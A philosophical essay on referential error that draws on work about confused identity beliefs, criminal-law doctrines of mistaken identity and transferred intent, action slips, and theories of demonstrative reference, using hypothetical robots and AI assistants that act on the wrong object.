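It is easier to attack the premise that taking B for A means believing that B is A. Unnsteinsson (2016), in *Confusion is corruptive belief in false identity*, distinguishes *combinatory* confusion, taking two things for one, from *separatory* confusion, taking one thing for two. The confusion is combinatory if a dog chases a rabbit behind a rock, a different rabbit runs out, and the dog carries on as if it were the same one. It is separatory if a dog with a bone in its mouth sees the bone's reflection in a pond and takes it for another bone.

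Separatory confusion raises a puzzle that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus. People had to discover that the morning star is the evening star, but not that the morning star is the morning star. So what people believe seems to depend on more than which objects their beliefs are about.

What an agent does seems to depend on more than which object it has in mind. Clarke (2022), in *Mental Filing Systems*, describes Pierre, who wants to go to Londres and is standing in a Paris station looking at a train to London. He forms no plan to board it until a stranger tells him that Londres is London. Peter, who is in Birmingham and wants to go to London, reads "London" on the departures board and heads for the platform without anyone telling him that London is London. Likewise, a robot with orders to destroy "lot 7" may stand in front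 of box A and do nothing if nobody has told it that box A's records list lot 7 under another name.

Ruth Millikan and Joseph Camp (2002) deny that acting on the wrong object can always be explained by a false identity belief, in the way that Pierre's inaction might be explained by the lack of a true one. In Millikan's example, which Unnsteinsson elaborates, the identical twins Bill and Biff trick an acquaintance into thinking that they are one man, called Phil. She has spent equal time with each and remembers everything about them under that name. To believe that Bill is Biff, she would need separate thoughts about Bill and Biff, but she has only her thought about "Phil". If that thought is about one twin, she has none about the other. If it is somehow about both together, she still doesn't have two thoughts to connect.

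Millikan concludes that confusion is a distinct kind of error, which damages the concepts people think with. Camp's *Précis of Confusion* (2007) similarly denies that a boy's error in taking two ants for one is a false belief de re. Krista Lawlor, in *Confused Thought and Modes of Presentation* (2005), agrees with Millikan that concepts can be confused but argues that this is no reason to give up Frege's idea that people think of objects in particular ways.

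Unlike the twins' acquaintance, the robot that turned back to the wrong box had two things to connect, its record of box A and its current view of a box. But suppose another robot saw box A on Monday and box B on Tuesday, took them for the same box, and pooled what it learned in one record. The record contains A's refrigeration alarm and B's intact seal. If the laboratory tells this robot to destroy the box that set off the alarm, it will destroy whichever of the two it comes across. It never had separate labels for A and B to connect.

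Unnsteinsson replies that a theorist doesn't have to describe confused people in their own terms. The acquaintance can't think "Bill is Biff", but people who know both twins can attribute this belief to her because it explains her actions. If Bella uses "Bill" for both men and greets Biff with "Hi, Bill", anyone would say she does so because she believes the man in front of her is Bill. For Unnsteinsson the belief is *implicit*. It works like a rule that her thinking follows, much as someone may always think of pepper after salt without thinking about the habit. Dogs and infants can have implicit beliefs, so the account doesn't require them to reason about identity. He also argues that Millikan's account has trouble explaining doubt, since people can wonder whether Bill is Biff, and wondering is neither merging two mental records nor splitting one.

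Unnsteinsson's account works well for the robot that turned back to the wrong box. A robot that gives "this is box A" a probability of 95 per cent, and asks before it acts, is treating the binding as agents treat beliefs, as something it could be wrong about. The robot with the pooled record has no such proposition to doubt, so it could be cautious about everything in its record and still have no reason to ask which box it had found.

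Rachel Goodman, in *Confusion and Explanation*, is willing to grant that people have implicit identity beliefs but denies that these explain their behaviour. She relies on an argument from John Campbell, which begins with a valid inference:

George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*.
George Eliot was born in Nuneaton.
So the author of *Middlemarch* was born in Nuneaton.

If the second line says "Mary Ann Evans", Eliot's real name, the inference is still about the same woman but is no longer formally valid. Adding the premise "George Eliot is Mary Ann Evans" makes it valid again. But if the content of a belief consists only of the things it is about, the added premise has the same content as "George Eliot is George Eliot" and doesn't help. Further identity premises raise the same problem, so the explanation never ends. Something besides content has to mark two thoughts as being about the same thing.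 Goodman mentions several candidates, including Frege's senses and the repetition of a mental symbol. She argues that once thoughts carry such a mark, no extra identity belief is needed to connect them.

A database works roughly this way. If a program stores "spoiled" and "on the left shelf" under the same key, it can act on both facts together without an entry stating that the spoiled thing is the thing on the left shelf.

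Unnsteinsson (2024), in *Inference and identity*, answers that the mind can have an identity built in as a rule instead of adding it as a premise, which stops the regress. He counts such a rule as an implicit belief. He adds that nothing weaker than identity would make the inference valid, because two concepts can be designed to track the same object without one object having both properties. Part of the disagreement is now about whether to call a rule or a shared key a belief. The choice of word matters because people expect a belief to change when its holder learns the truth, and a shared key may not.

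A case from the philosopher Boghossian shows how hard this error can be to find. Peter remembers seeing Pavarotti floating on Lake Taupo in New Zealand. Someone then moves him, without his noticing, to Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth with its own Pavarotti. After some time there, his new thoughts about "Pavarotti" are about the local singer, but his memory is still about the original one. He reasons that whoever floats on water gets wet, that Pavarotti floated on Lake Taupo, and that Pavarotti therefore got wet. Both premises are true, but "Pavarotti" refers to the original singer in the premise and the local one in the conclusion. Peter has therefore drawn a conclusion about someone he never saw on a lake, and he cannot discover the mistake by reflection. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* (2010) discusses a similar shift between two meanings of "water" and finds no obvious fault in the reasoner's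 logical skills.

Boghossian used such cases against *externalism*, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Pérez Otero (2014), in *Boghossian's Inference Argument against Content Externalism Reversed*, argues that they are a problem for every theory of content. They also make it awkward to reduce referential error to false belief. Someone who checked Peter's premises one at a time would find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in combining them as if they were about the same man. An assistant makes the same mistake when it reads a note about one Alex and applies it to another. To call this a false belief, we have to say Peter implicitly believes that the two men are the same man, although he has no idea that there are two.

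### Whether the belief can be false

A belief can be false only if it has a definite content, and confusing two things may leave a belief without one. Unnsteinsson himself holds that confusion corrupts reference, because a name is supposed to direct a listener to one thing, and someone who confuses Bill with Biff directs the listener to two.

Radulescu (2025), in *Separatory Confusion Does Not Corrupt*, accepts this for people who mistake two things for one. A father buys his daughter a teddy bear called Bill, then buys an identical one and secretly swaps them every night. Years later she says "I really loved Bill". She means the one bear she thinks she owned, and since there was no such bear, she has probably not referred to anything.

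Radulescu disagrees with Unnsteinsson about people who take one thing for two. In an example that goes back to Kripke, Peter doesn't realise that Paderewski the politician is also Paderewski the pianist. He meets Paderewski at a political event and tells him "Paderewski is my favorite pianist". According to Unnsteinsson, Peter intends to refer to Paderewski and also intends not to refer to the man in front of him, who is Paderewski, so his intentions don't pick out anyone. Radulescu replies that Peter's intention to refer picks out one man, whatever else Peter intends. Someone who believes that the Earth is flat doesn't intend to talk about a sphere, yet Unnsteinsson agrees that this person is talking about the Earth. Unnsteinsson had argued in *Elms, Beeches, and Olive Branches* (2022) that beliefs about identity are special because they sometimes make it hard to determine what a name refers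 to, which other false beliefs don't seem to do. That is convincing for the teddy bears, where there are two candidates, but much less so for Paderewski, where there is only one.

The label "box A" in the pooled record is like the name "Bill" as the daughter uses it. The provisional definition of a referential error compares *b*(ℓ), the object the agent's label is bound to, with *b*\*(ℓ), the object the principal means. If a label draws equally on two boxes, *b*(ℓ) may not exist, even though the robot will certainly crush something. Camp goes further and holds that confused thought is neither true nor false, although reasoning with it can still be valid or invalid. If he is right, a robot with a pooled record doesn't have a false belief about which box is which, and the reductive argument fails for it.

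A more formal difficulty arises even when every name refers. A *possible world* is a complete way things could have been, and a name is *rigid* if it stands for the same thing in every world where that thing exists. Kripke argued that ordinary names are rigid. Suppose "A" and "B" are rigid names for two boxes. Box B could have held the spoiled batch, or stood where A stands, but it could not have been box A, so "B is A" is true in no possible world.

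One common model treats the content of a belief as the set of worlds in which it is true. Write |*p*| for the set of worlds in which *p* is true, and *W* for the set of worlds that fit everything the robot believes. The robot believes *p* exactly when

*W* ⊆ |*p*|,

that is, when *p* is true in every world in *W*. For the robot's mistake,

|B is A| = ∅,

where ∅ is the empty set. Only the empty set fits inside the empty set, so a robot that believes "B is A" must have *W* = ∅. But the empty set fits inside every set, so this robot also believes everything else, including that the vaccine is spoiled and that it isn't. The model also gives its mistake the same content as "2 + 2 = 5". Correcting the robot is no easier to describe, because "B is not A" is true in every world in which the boxes exist and so rules nothing out.

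According to Unnsteinsson, Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that nobody can believe what is metaphysically impossible. On that view, the robot never believed that B is A, so taking B for A must be something other than a belief. Most people would rather change the model, which can be done in three main ways.

One is to replace the names with descriptions. The robot believes "the box in front of me is the box I saw earlier". This is true in some possible worlds but false in the actual one, so the error reduces to an ordinary false belief. Palmira explains a related idea using water, which could not have been anything but H₂O, although the stuff in the lakes might, for all anyone can know without investigation, have turned out to be something else. Similarly, box B could not have been box A, but the box in front of the robot might, for all the robot could tell, have turned out to be the one it saw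 earlier. The drawback is that the robot needs a description that fits only the right box. If it recorded only box A's size, colour and label, its belief that the box in front of it has those features is true of box B as well. A robot with a pooled record saw two boxes earlier, so "the box I saw earlier" doesn't single out either.

Frege's own solution was that the content of a belief consists of *senses*, or ways of thinking of things, instead of the things themselves. The robot thinks of one box as the one it remembers and of another as the one it sees, and it falsely believes that these are the same box. This also restores the reduction, and it doesn't require the robot to put either way of thinking into words. But the robot needs two senses, because with only one way of thinking about both boxes, it could believe only that box A is box A, which is true.

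The third repair uses *mental files*, which are stores of information that a thinker treats as being about one thing. Clarke argues that a file is defined by what it causes a thinker to do with the information in it, and that it doesn't have to represent anything. On this account, the robot has put what it sees into the wrong file, or has kept one file where it needed two. This avoids the formal problem, because a filing mistake doesn't need to be true in any possible world. But it no longer reduces the error to a false belief, unless the way the file works counts as an implicit belief, as Unnsteinsson holds.

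### Correcting only the binding

The claim that acting on the wrong object is only a false belief is most convincing when an agent had two ways of picking things out and wrongly took them to pick out the same thing. The false belief then explains the act, as in everyday explanations of people's mistakes. The agent can hold this belief with more or less confidence, and senses or descriptions can supply its content.

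The claim that some referential errors can't be reduced to false beliefs is strongest for pooled records, with Peter's equivocation as a further case. It depends on the disputed assumption that an agent with a single label can't have even an implicit belief about two things. Unnsteinsson gives a reasonable answer to that assumption, but his answer describes the agent in terms that the agent doesn't have.

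One could also accept the reduction and keep the category, and Unnsteinsson comes close to doing so. He thinks that confusion consists of false beliefs about identity, but he also calls it a distinctive malfunction of the capacity to recognise things again. There is a good reason to single these beliefs out. A robot that misreads a test has one property wrong. A robot that believes "this is box A" will infer, for any property *F* whatever,

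if box A is *F*, then this is *F*.

When the agent mistakes another box for box A, it applies box A's contents, expiry date and permission to destroy to that box, however accurate its information about box A is. A barcode might prevent this mistake, but better information about the vaccine wouldn't. For an engineer, that difference is enough to justify a separate category, whichever theory of belief is correct.

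We can test whether a failure is a referential error by correcting the agent's binding so that *b*(ℓ) = *b*\*(ℓ) and running the agent again in the same situation. Its goal and other beliefs should stay unchanged, except for conclusions it drew from the old binding. If it now acts on the right object, the binding was at fault.

The exception is necessary because the robot that mistook B for A also believes "this box holds the spoiled batch", and it must be able to drop that belief. The robot that misread the test holds the same belief for a different reason, so it keeps the belief and still crushes B. The robot that aims to destroy all vaccine still crushes both boxes. A robot whose arm slipped may well succeed on the second run, so it is better to compare many runs with the correction to many without it.

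The test alone can't settle whether a binding is a belief. Unnsteinsson uses a similar comparison to support his own view: in his examples, replacing a false identity belief with the true one would be enough to correct the reasoning. Millikan could accept the same result and describe it as the repair of a concept. Varying how the correction reaches the agent is more informative. Someone can tell the robot "that isn't box A" instead of editing the binding. The robot that turned back to the wrong box needs only this information. It breaks the link between its record and the box it sees, and looks for the other box.

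Telling the robot with the pooled record that there are two boxes fixes much less. It now has a true belief about how many boxes there are, but it still can't tell which one set off the alarm. Someone has to work out which box each entry in the record came from, and that may be impossible if the robot never stored the time and place of its observations. Even if a defender of the reduction describes the remaining problem as ignorance about which box is which, ignorance is not a false belief, and the record was already damaged before anyone corrected the robot.

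## Mistaking the target and missing the target

Anyone who objects that a referential error is only a failure of execution is comparing the robot to an archer who misses. Criminal lawyers have argued about this comparison for more than four centuries, because people who set out to kill one person sometimes kill another, and courts must decide what crime that is.

In *error in persona* ("mistake about the person"), the attacker hits the person they aimed at but is wrong about who that person is. For example, Hamlet stabs the man behind the curtain, believing him to be Claudius, and kills Polonius. In *aberratio ictus* ("the going astray of the blow"), the attacker isn't mistaken about anyone's identity, but the blow misses and hits someone else. *Mistaken Identity of the Victim in Criminal Law* (2021), a note on South African law and the source of the Hamlet example, adds *error in obiecto*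 for mistakes about things, as when someone burns down building A thinking it is building B.

Write *t* for the object an agent means to act on, *a* for the object it aims at, and *h* for the object it hits. Then

mistaken identity: *t* ≠ *a* and *a* = *h*

miss: *t* = *a* and *a* ≠ *h*.

For the robot that mistook B for A, *t* is box A, while *a* and *h* are box B. For the robot whose arm slipped, *t* and *a* are box A, and only *h* is box B. *Mistaken Identity and Error in Performance* (Ghanayim and Kremnitzer, 2014) instead counts one deviation from the attacker's plan in mistaken identity and two in a miss, where the blow leaves its path and also lands on an unintended victim.

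The comparison with the archer fails because better aim only prevents missing a target, not mistaking it. A more accurate archer would have spared the bystander. Hamlet's thrust went where he intended, so better aim would only have made him more likely to kill Polonius. Recognising a target may well be a skill too, but practice at hitting targets doesn't improve it.

### Transferred intent

In many legal systems, an attacker who kills one person after mistaking them for another is guilty of murder, while one who misses the intended victim and kills someone else may not be. South African law defines murder as the unlawful and intentional killing of another living person. Hamlet's killing of Polonius would fit that definition, because he meant to stab the man behind the curtain, even though he thought it was the king. The athlete Oscar Pistorius fired through a toilet door at someone he said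 he thought was an intruder and killed his girlfriend. The trial court acquitted him of murder, partly because he had not foreseen that *she* would die. The appeal court convicted him, holding that a killer need not know who the victim is.

An attacker who misses had no such intention towards the person he hit. In South Africa and Germany, courts do not carry his intention over from one person to the other. The usual alternative is to convict him of attempting to kill the person he aimed at and, if he was careless, of a lesser homicide against the person who died. (Some German scholars would treat the miss like a mistake of identity.)

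English and American courts generally convict a killer of murder whether he mistook the victim for someone else or aimed at someone else and missed. Under the doctrine of transferred intent, which English lawyers usually call transferred malice, an intention to kill one person counts as an intention to kill whoever dies instead. *Transferred Intent* (Husak, 1996) reconstructs the argument that makes the doctrine seem necessary. In the example, Smith shoots at Black, misses, and kills White, a bystander in plain view.

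1. Murder is the intentional killing of a human being.
2. Smith committed murder only if he intentionally killed some particular human being, either Black or White.
3. Smith did not kill Black.
4. Smith did not kill White intentionally.

It follows that Smith is not a murderer, which most people find hard to accept. Transferred intent blocks the conclusion by treating premise 4 as false. Westen, in *The Significance of Transferred Intent* (2013), reports that commentators acknowledge that this is a fiction but disagree about whether it produces just results. Those Husak calls *purists* accept the argument and would convict Smith of attempted murder and manslaughter. *Abolitionists* think the fiction isn't needed to make Smith a murderer, usually because they reject premise 2. In their view, it is enough that he intended to kill a human being and killed one.

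This is close to the difference between de re and de dicto goals. Roughly, the two sides require

purist: ∃*x* (Smith intended to kill *x* ∧ Smith killed *x*)

abolitionist: Smith intended that ∃*x* (Smith kills *x*) ∧ ∃*x* (Smith killed *x*).

Another of Husak's cases shows that the purist's line is only approximate. Arthur wants two people dead and fires one bullet at each, but each bullet kills the other person. He intended to kill both and did, so he satisfies the formula twice. But neither shot killed the person Arthur meant it for, so on the purist's argument neither killing was intentional. Husak doubts that anyone is happy to acquit Arthur of both murders.

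In a footnote, Husak also asks, but does not answer, why a killing counts as intentional when the attacker mistakes the victim's identity but not when he misses. A plausible answer is that Hamlet had two intentions, to kill Claudius and to kill the man behind the curtain, and thought one thrust would fulfil both. It fulfilled only the second. Smith's shot fulfilled neither of the corresponding intentions, because White was neither Black nor the man Smith aimed at. A referential error can therefore involve a successful act, if one describes the act by the object in front of the agent.

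### Whether it matters which victim

The abolitionist's best argument is moral. The lawyer C. M. V. Clarkson, writing about accomplices, points out that all human life has equal value and asks, "Why should the identity of the victim make any difference?"

Shachar Eldar (2015), in *Examining Intent through the Lens of Complicity*, defends the opposite view, that an intention is about a specific object. Eldar thinks that intuitions reach a stalemate in cases with a single attacker, and so adds a second person. Suppose a gunman is aiming at Ann, and an onlooker who wants Ben dead either knocks the gunman's arm so that the bullet hits Ben or tells the gunman that Ben is Ann. If all that matters is the intention to kill *a person*, the onlooker has changed nothing important, since the gunman was going to kill a person and did. Yet the onlooker seems responsible for Ben's death in particular. If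 the onlooker had merely diverted the bullet into a gas tank, so that Ann died in the explosion, there would be much less reason to treat the onlooker as the killer. Changing the victim therefore matters in a way that changing the method does not. Eldar also takes this analysis to support treating misses and mistakes of identity alike.

Husak would drop the fiction and sentence Smith as severely as a murderer. Tomlin (2022), in *Accidentally Killing on Purpose*, replies that a conviction also records what the offender did and to whom. A conviction for murdering White leaves out Black, whom Smith tried to kill. A court could add a conviction for attempted murder, but Tomlin thinks this would count the intention to kill Black twice.

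Clarkson's argument is much weaker outside the criminal law. Murder is wrong whoever the victim is, so a law against it can ignore the victim's identity. But an instruction to destroy the spoiled batch specifies which batch to destroy, and in the two-box example the difference between the boxes is worth 110 points. Even lawyers who hold that mistaken identity is irrelevant say so only of objects of the same nature and kind. If a robot is asked to fetch a chair from a stack of identical chairs, it doesn't matter which one it takes, but the laboratory cares whether the vaccine destroyed is spoiled or good.

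### When one person acts for another

In the English case of Saunders and Archer, which legal writers date to 1573, 1576 or 1577, Saunders wanted to kill his wife, and Archer supplied the poison. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She passed it to their daughter, who ate it and died. According to the summary *Rex v Saunders and Archer*, Saunders was guilty of murdering his daughter, while his wife, who knew nothing of the poison, was innocent. Archer was acquitted. The presiding judge told Edmund Plowden, who reported the case, that the court had delayed publishing the acquittal so that Archer could seek an amnesty and the ruling would not become a precedent.

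Commentators still disagree about Archer. David Lanham thinks the acquittal was wrong because the girl's death resulted directly from the attempt on her mother. Eldar defends it, arguing that Saunders saw his daughter with the apple and did nothing, which made her death a new intentional killing that Archer had not agreed to. In Eldar's view, if Saunders had tried to save her and failed, her death would have been an accident and both men would be liable. On this reading, Saunders knew the apple had reached the wrong person before she ate it. Similarly, a software assistant that detects it has opened a message to the wrong Alex, and sends the contract anyway, is not making a referential error.

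The Prussian case of Rose and Rosahl is much closer to the robot's mistake. According to Kindhäuser's *Skript zur Vorlesung Strafrecht AT*, Rosahl promised Rose a reward for shooting a carpenter called Schliebe. Rose, who knew Schliebe well, lay in wait for him. At dusk he mistook a man called Harnisch for Schliebe and shot him dead. In 1859 Prussia's highest court held that the mistake made no difference to either man's guilt, so Rosahl was liable for instigating Harnisch's murder.

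Rosahl himself had made no mistake about anyone. He meant Schliebe, named him, and gave the job to someone who could recognise Schliebe. Heinrich (2025) sets out three theories German lawyers have developed about such an instigator.

| Theory | Effect of the agent's mistake on the instigator | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | None: an instigator who caused the decision to kill answers for the agent's mistake | If the agent notices and then kills the right person too, the instigator is liable for two murders after ordering one |
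| Essential deviation | It depends on how far events departed from the instigator's intention, or on whether the instigator left it to the agent to pick out the victim | The test is vague |
| Miss | For the instigator, the agent's mistake is a blow gone astray | It treats the person who started everything more leniently than the killer |

The third theory, which Heinrich says his own textbook supports, is based on the idea that it should make no difference whether someone sends out a mechanical tool that goes off course or a human one who errs. On this view, Rose was wrong about who was in front of him, and Rosahl was wrong about how events would unfold.

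A user with one Alex in mind tells an AI assistant to "send the contract to Alex", and the assistant sends it to a different Alex. The assistant sent the contract to the person it had chosen, so its mistake was one of identity. From the user's side, the plan was right but was carried out wrongly. Whether the mix-up is a failure of execution therefore depends partly on whose act is being described. An engineer who has to fix the assistant needs to treat it as a mistake of identity.

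A further question is who should answer for the mix-up. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2024), considered a man who wanted a family's garage burned down and recruited an acquaintance to do it. He drove the acquaintance past the property in the dark, pointed it out briefly, and sent a screenshot with the wrong address. The arsonists followed Google Maps to a house 500 metres from the target and set fire to its garage. The next day the instigator saw that his target was untouched and told them to try again. They returned to the same wrong house, lit another fire and reported that the job was done. The instigator discovered the mix-up only when the acquaintance showed him the house. He then drove the acquaintance to the right property and told him to burn "this house", which the arsonists did, causing 1.6 million euros of damage.

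The court upheld his conviction for all three fires. It held that an agent's mistake of identity doesn't help the instigator if the departure from the plan was foreseeable from general experience. Here the brief look in the dark and the false address had created that risk. The later fires counted separately because he had persuaded the arsonists afresh each time. Repeating the order was useless because the arsonists still had the same wrong house in mind, and their report of success was sincere.

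Kindhäuser describes a view on which the answer depends on whether the agent followed the instigator's instructions. If it did, or if the instructions were too general to prevent the mix-up, the mistake is also the instigator's. If the agent confused an address that the instigator had written down correctly, the instigator's plan has gone astray. This seems about right for the assistant too. A user who types only "Alex", knowing that there are two, has left the choice open and shares the mistake. If the user gives the full address and the assistant sends the contract elsewhere, the user's plan has gone astray. The parallel has limits, since the instigators were criminals and the user has done nothing wrong, but foreseeability is also a sensible test of whether a user's instructions were careful enough.

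### Right beliefs and the wrong object

Someone can act on the wrong object without a mistaken judgement or bad aim. In *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), the psychologist Donald Norman describes a student who came home from jogging, took off his sweaty shirt and meant to throw it into the laundry basket, but threw it into the toilet. Bad aim doesn't explain the error, because the basket was in a different room.

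Norman called this kind of lapse a *description error* in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981). In his account, people guide routine acts by a description of what to do, which may be too sparse to single out one object. "Throw it into the open container" fits a basket and a toilet equally well. The resulting error is usually the right act on the wrong object, and it is more likely when the two objects have more in common.

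James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), separates *slips*, in which people fail to carry out their plan as intended, from *mistakes*, in which the plan itself is inadequate because they judged or reasoned badly. Hamlet made a mistake. He judged that the man behind the curtain was Claudius, and carried out the resulting plan as intended. A robot whose arm jerks sideways has made a slip, and so has the student. But Reason also counts some perceptual confusions as slips, such as when people doing a routine task accept an object because it looks like the right one or is where the right one usually is. A robot that turns back to the wrong box could therefore have made either a mistake or a slip, depending on whether it judged the box to be A or just carried on with its routine.

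As in mistaken identity, the student hit what he aimed at, and it was the wrong thing. But he had no false belief about which object was which. If somebody had stopped him mid-throw and asked where the laundry basket was, he would have pointed towards the other room. Reducing every such error to a false belief would require saying that he implicitly believed, for a second, that the toilet was the basket. That seems strained, because the only evidence for the belief is the throw it is supposed to explain.

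A slip of selection like the student's is best classed as an execution error, because he had correctly identified the basket and his bindings needed no correction. It is an unusual execution error, though, since practice at throwing wouldn't prevent it. Making the two containers look less alike might prevent it, and would also help someone who really did confuse them.

A software assistant can make a slip of selection. For example, it may work out correctly which Alex should get the contract and then enter the other Alex's address. The log of its actions would look the same if it had believed all along that the address belonged to the right Alex. Asking the assistant whose address it has entered, before it sends anything, could distinguish the two errors. An assistant that is mistaken about the address will name the Alex the user meant, while one that slipped can check the address and see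 that it belongs to the other Alex.

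## What fixes the object of "this" and "that"

A user who tells an assistant "delete this one" hasn't named or described the file. "This" is a demonstrative, a word whose referent depends on the context in which it is used, so knowing English isn't enough to tell which file the user means.

The word "I" also refers to different people on different occasions, but a single rule covers them all. David Kaplan called such a rule the *character* of a word. It takes the context in which someone uses the word and gives what the word stands for there:

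character of "I": context *c* ↦ the speaker in *c*

character of "that": context *c* ↦ ?

Anyone who knows the rule that "I" refers to the speaker can understand the word when a stranger uses it. People also understand strangers who say "that", so they seem to know some rule for it too. *A puzzle about demonstratives and semantic competence* (Speaks, 2016) goes through the rules philosophers have proposed and concludes that each either picks the wrong object in some cases or is one a listener couldn't follow.

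### The picture on the wall

The standard test case comes from Kaplan's essay *Dthat* (1978). Without turning to look, Kaplan points behind him to the place on his wall where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has long hung, and says, "That is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century." He doesn't know that someone has replaced it with a picture of Spiro Agnew, the American vice-president.

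Kaplan's statement is true if "that" refers to Carnap's picture and false if it refers to Agnew's. If it refers to neither, the statement may be neither true nor false. Kaplan himself judged that it is not true, "no matter how hard I intend Carnap's picture".

The simplest theory that agrees with him is that "that" refers to whatever the speaker points at. This makes sense because listeners can see where a speaker points without reading her mind. Una Stojnić and colleagues support the theory with an example in which a speaker says "She is happy" and means to point at Ann, but her hand gets stuck and points at Sue. They think the speaker has said that Sue is happy, because a listener can object that Sue isn't. Pavese and Radulescu, in *Intentionalism out of control*, reply that the speaker hasn't pointed at Sue, because her hand getting stuck is something that happened to her rather than something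 she did. Stojnić has since defended the view that pointing gestures belong to the syntax of a sentence, though Georgi, in *Demonstratives, Gestures, and Logical Form*, finds weaknesses in her arguments.

Cases without a gesture are harder for this theory. If one student in a small class is snoring, a teacher can say "Wake that student up" without pointing. Even when there is a gesture, it rarely singles out one thing. Kaplan's finger is aimed at Agnew's picture, but also at its frame and the nail it hangs on. If we say that he pointed at whichever of these he meant, then his intention helps fix the object.

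### Speakers who intend two things

By 1989 Kaplan had changed his mind and held that the speaker's *directing intention* fixes the referent, and that the gesture only helps the audience, as speaking slowly and loudly does. This resolves the cases of the snoring student and the nail, but not the original case, because Kaplan had two intentions there, to refer to Carnap's picture and to refer to the picture he was pointing at.

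Jeffrey King has been inclined to say that when a speaker's intentions pick out different objects, "this" or "that" refers to nothing. In a counterexample from Speaks, a carnival player pays to choose one of many plastic balls, one of which contains $100. Having been falsely told that the money is in ball 58, he points at that ball and says "That ball." The money is in ball 113. He intended to refer both to the ball he was pointing at and to the winning ball, but he has plainly chosen ball 58.

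Kent Bach proposed that the object is fixed by the intention the speaker wants the audience to recognise, namely that they identify the object in a certain way, for instance as the one he is pointing at. On this proposal, the speaker refers to Agnew's picture. But a speaker can have two such intentions. Suppose the player has seen the winning ball before, calls it Larry, and wants the attendant to recognise that he is choosing Larry. He still gets ball 58, and Bach's proposal doesn't explain why.

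A more recent version ranks a speaker's intentions by how close they are to the act. Tamburini (2024), in *Proximal intentions intentionalism*, sets it out using the fact that people do some things *by* doing others, as a student volunteers by raising her hand. Her intention to raise her hand is *proximal*, and her intention to volunteer, which explains it, is *distal*. Similarly, Kaplan means to refer to Carnap's picture by referring to the picture behind him. If the proximal intention always determines the object, "that" refers to Agnew's picture. This answer is attractive because the ranking comes from a general theory of action and wasn't invented for the case.

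Tamburini nevertheless thinks it fails. Suppose Kaplan remembers Carnap's picture as a painting, and Agnew's is a photograph. We could equally well describe his proximal intention as an intention to refer to "the picture behind me" or to "the painting behind me". The first description fits Agnew's picture and the second fits nothing, and the ranking gives no reason to prefer the first.

Radulescu (2019), in *A Defence of Intentionalism about Demonstratives*, holds, without using a ranking, that a demonstrative refers to the object of the thought the speaker intends to express. On this view, if Kaplan was expressing a memory of Carnap's picture and pointed only to help his audience, he referred to Carnap's picture and spoke truly. If he had merged the two pictures in one thought, he probably referred to nothing. Reference does not depend on whether the audience can follow. Someone who waves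 vaguely at a crowded beach and says "She is athletic" fails as a communicator but still refers to the woman the speaker has in mind.

The awkward case for this view is a speaker who raps on a table while thinking of a bicycle and says "This is a nice ride." Radulescu accepts that she may have referred to the bicycle, at least if she absent-mindedly thought her meaning was obvious. Michaelson (2013), in *This and That*, agrees that intentions fix reference but argues that the conventions for using each word restrict what a speaker's intentions can achieve.

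### What the speaker perceives and what the audience notices

Michael Devitt thinks that intentions to refer explain nothing. In *The irrelevance of intentions to refer* (Devitt 2021), he discusses someone trapped in a zoo cage with a crocodile who says "This is a pretty bad situation." She needs a thought about the situation, but she hardly needs another about what her word refers to. Three-year-olds use "that" well, probably without any concept of reference. In his view, the word refers to an object through a causal connection that forms when the speaker perceives the object. Kaplan had often seen Carnap's picture but never Agnew's, so "that" refers to Carnap's. Pointing is a separate device with its own convention, which requires the speaker to point towards the object in mind, and Kaplan fails to do this.

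Siegel (2002), in *The Role of Perception in Demonstrative Reference*, argues that an intention anchored in perception fixes the referent in what she calls basic cases. In these, a speaker perceives an object, intends to refer to it, and can do so because she perceives it. The account doesn't cover Kaplan's case, because he can't see the picture behind him. Siegel doesn't consider this a defect, since she sees no reason why one mechanism should explain every use of "that".

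The two accounts disagree about an example from Marga Reimer. A woman sees her keys on a desk beside her officemate's. She reaches for hers without looking, picks up the officemate's keys and says "These are mine." For Siegel, "these" refers to the keys in the woman's hand, because she is touching them now and only remembers seeing her own. For Devitt, it refers to her own keys, so she has said something true while holding the wrong set. Siegel's verdict seems better, since the officemate could naturally reply, "No, those are mine."

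Perception can also link a speaker to two objects at once. In one of Siegel's cases, a salesman reaches into a display cabinet and touches a blue tie. Through the glass top he sees a colleague's hand on a red tie, mistakes the hand for his own, and says "This one is red." Siegel's account allows either that he referred to both ties or that he referred to neither. Devitt says of a similar case that the word partially refers to each object. Neither answer identifies a single tie, so neither would help a customer who has asked for "this one". Colin McGinn's example raises a different difficulty. A factory inspector points at a car without looking and says "This car is roadworthy." He seems to refer to the car, although he has never perceived it.

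The remaining approach takes the audience's side, so that "that" refers to whatever is most noticeable, or *salient*, in the situation. It explains the snoring student without a gesture. In Kaplan's case it favours Agnew's picture, which is what anyone following his finger would notice. (Allyson Mount's stricter version requires everyone in the conversation to be attending to the same object and to know it. Kaplan isn't attending to Agnew's picture, so on that version he apparently refers to nothing.)

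Speaks gives a counterexample to the view that "that" refers to the most noticeable object. Two people are trapped in a room with a tiger, and one says "Let's make a run for that door." The tiger is much more noticeable than the door. Defining the referent as whatever the remark makes *more* noticeable doesn't help, because the remark draws attention to the door only because the listener has already understood which thing "that door" refers to. Appealing to what an ideal listener would choose has the same drawback, because it doesn't explain how the ideal listener chooses.

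Tamburini suggests that there may be no theory that both matches people's ordinary judgements and states exact conditions for reference. Anyone building an agent therefore has no agreed rule to program.

### How people interpret a pointing robot

Tamburini also separates the facts that make a word refer to something from the facts that listeners use to work out what it refers to. Experiments on pointing mostly concern the second. For *That and There*, Alikhani, Khalid and colleagues (2019) collected about 7,290 judgements from people who watched animations of a simulated robot arm. The robot pointed at an object and then at a place, and in many trials the words "Put that there" accompanied the pointing. The viewers then judged whether a picture of a possible result was correct, incorrect or ambiguous.

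In the basic version, a single mug stood on the table. To see how much inaccuracy people would tolerate, the experimenters kept the gesture the same and varied the mug's position within cones of 45, 67.5 and 90 degrees around the line of pointing. They varied the place where the mug ended up in the same way. Most people accepted that the robot meant the mug even when the finger pointed well away from it. They were much stricter about the place, and more often called the result incorrect or ambiguous. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.00096) and persisted with a different robot arm and without speech.

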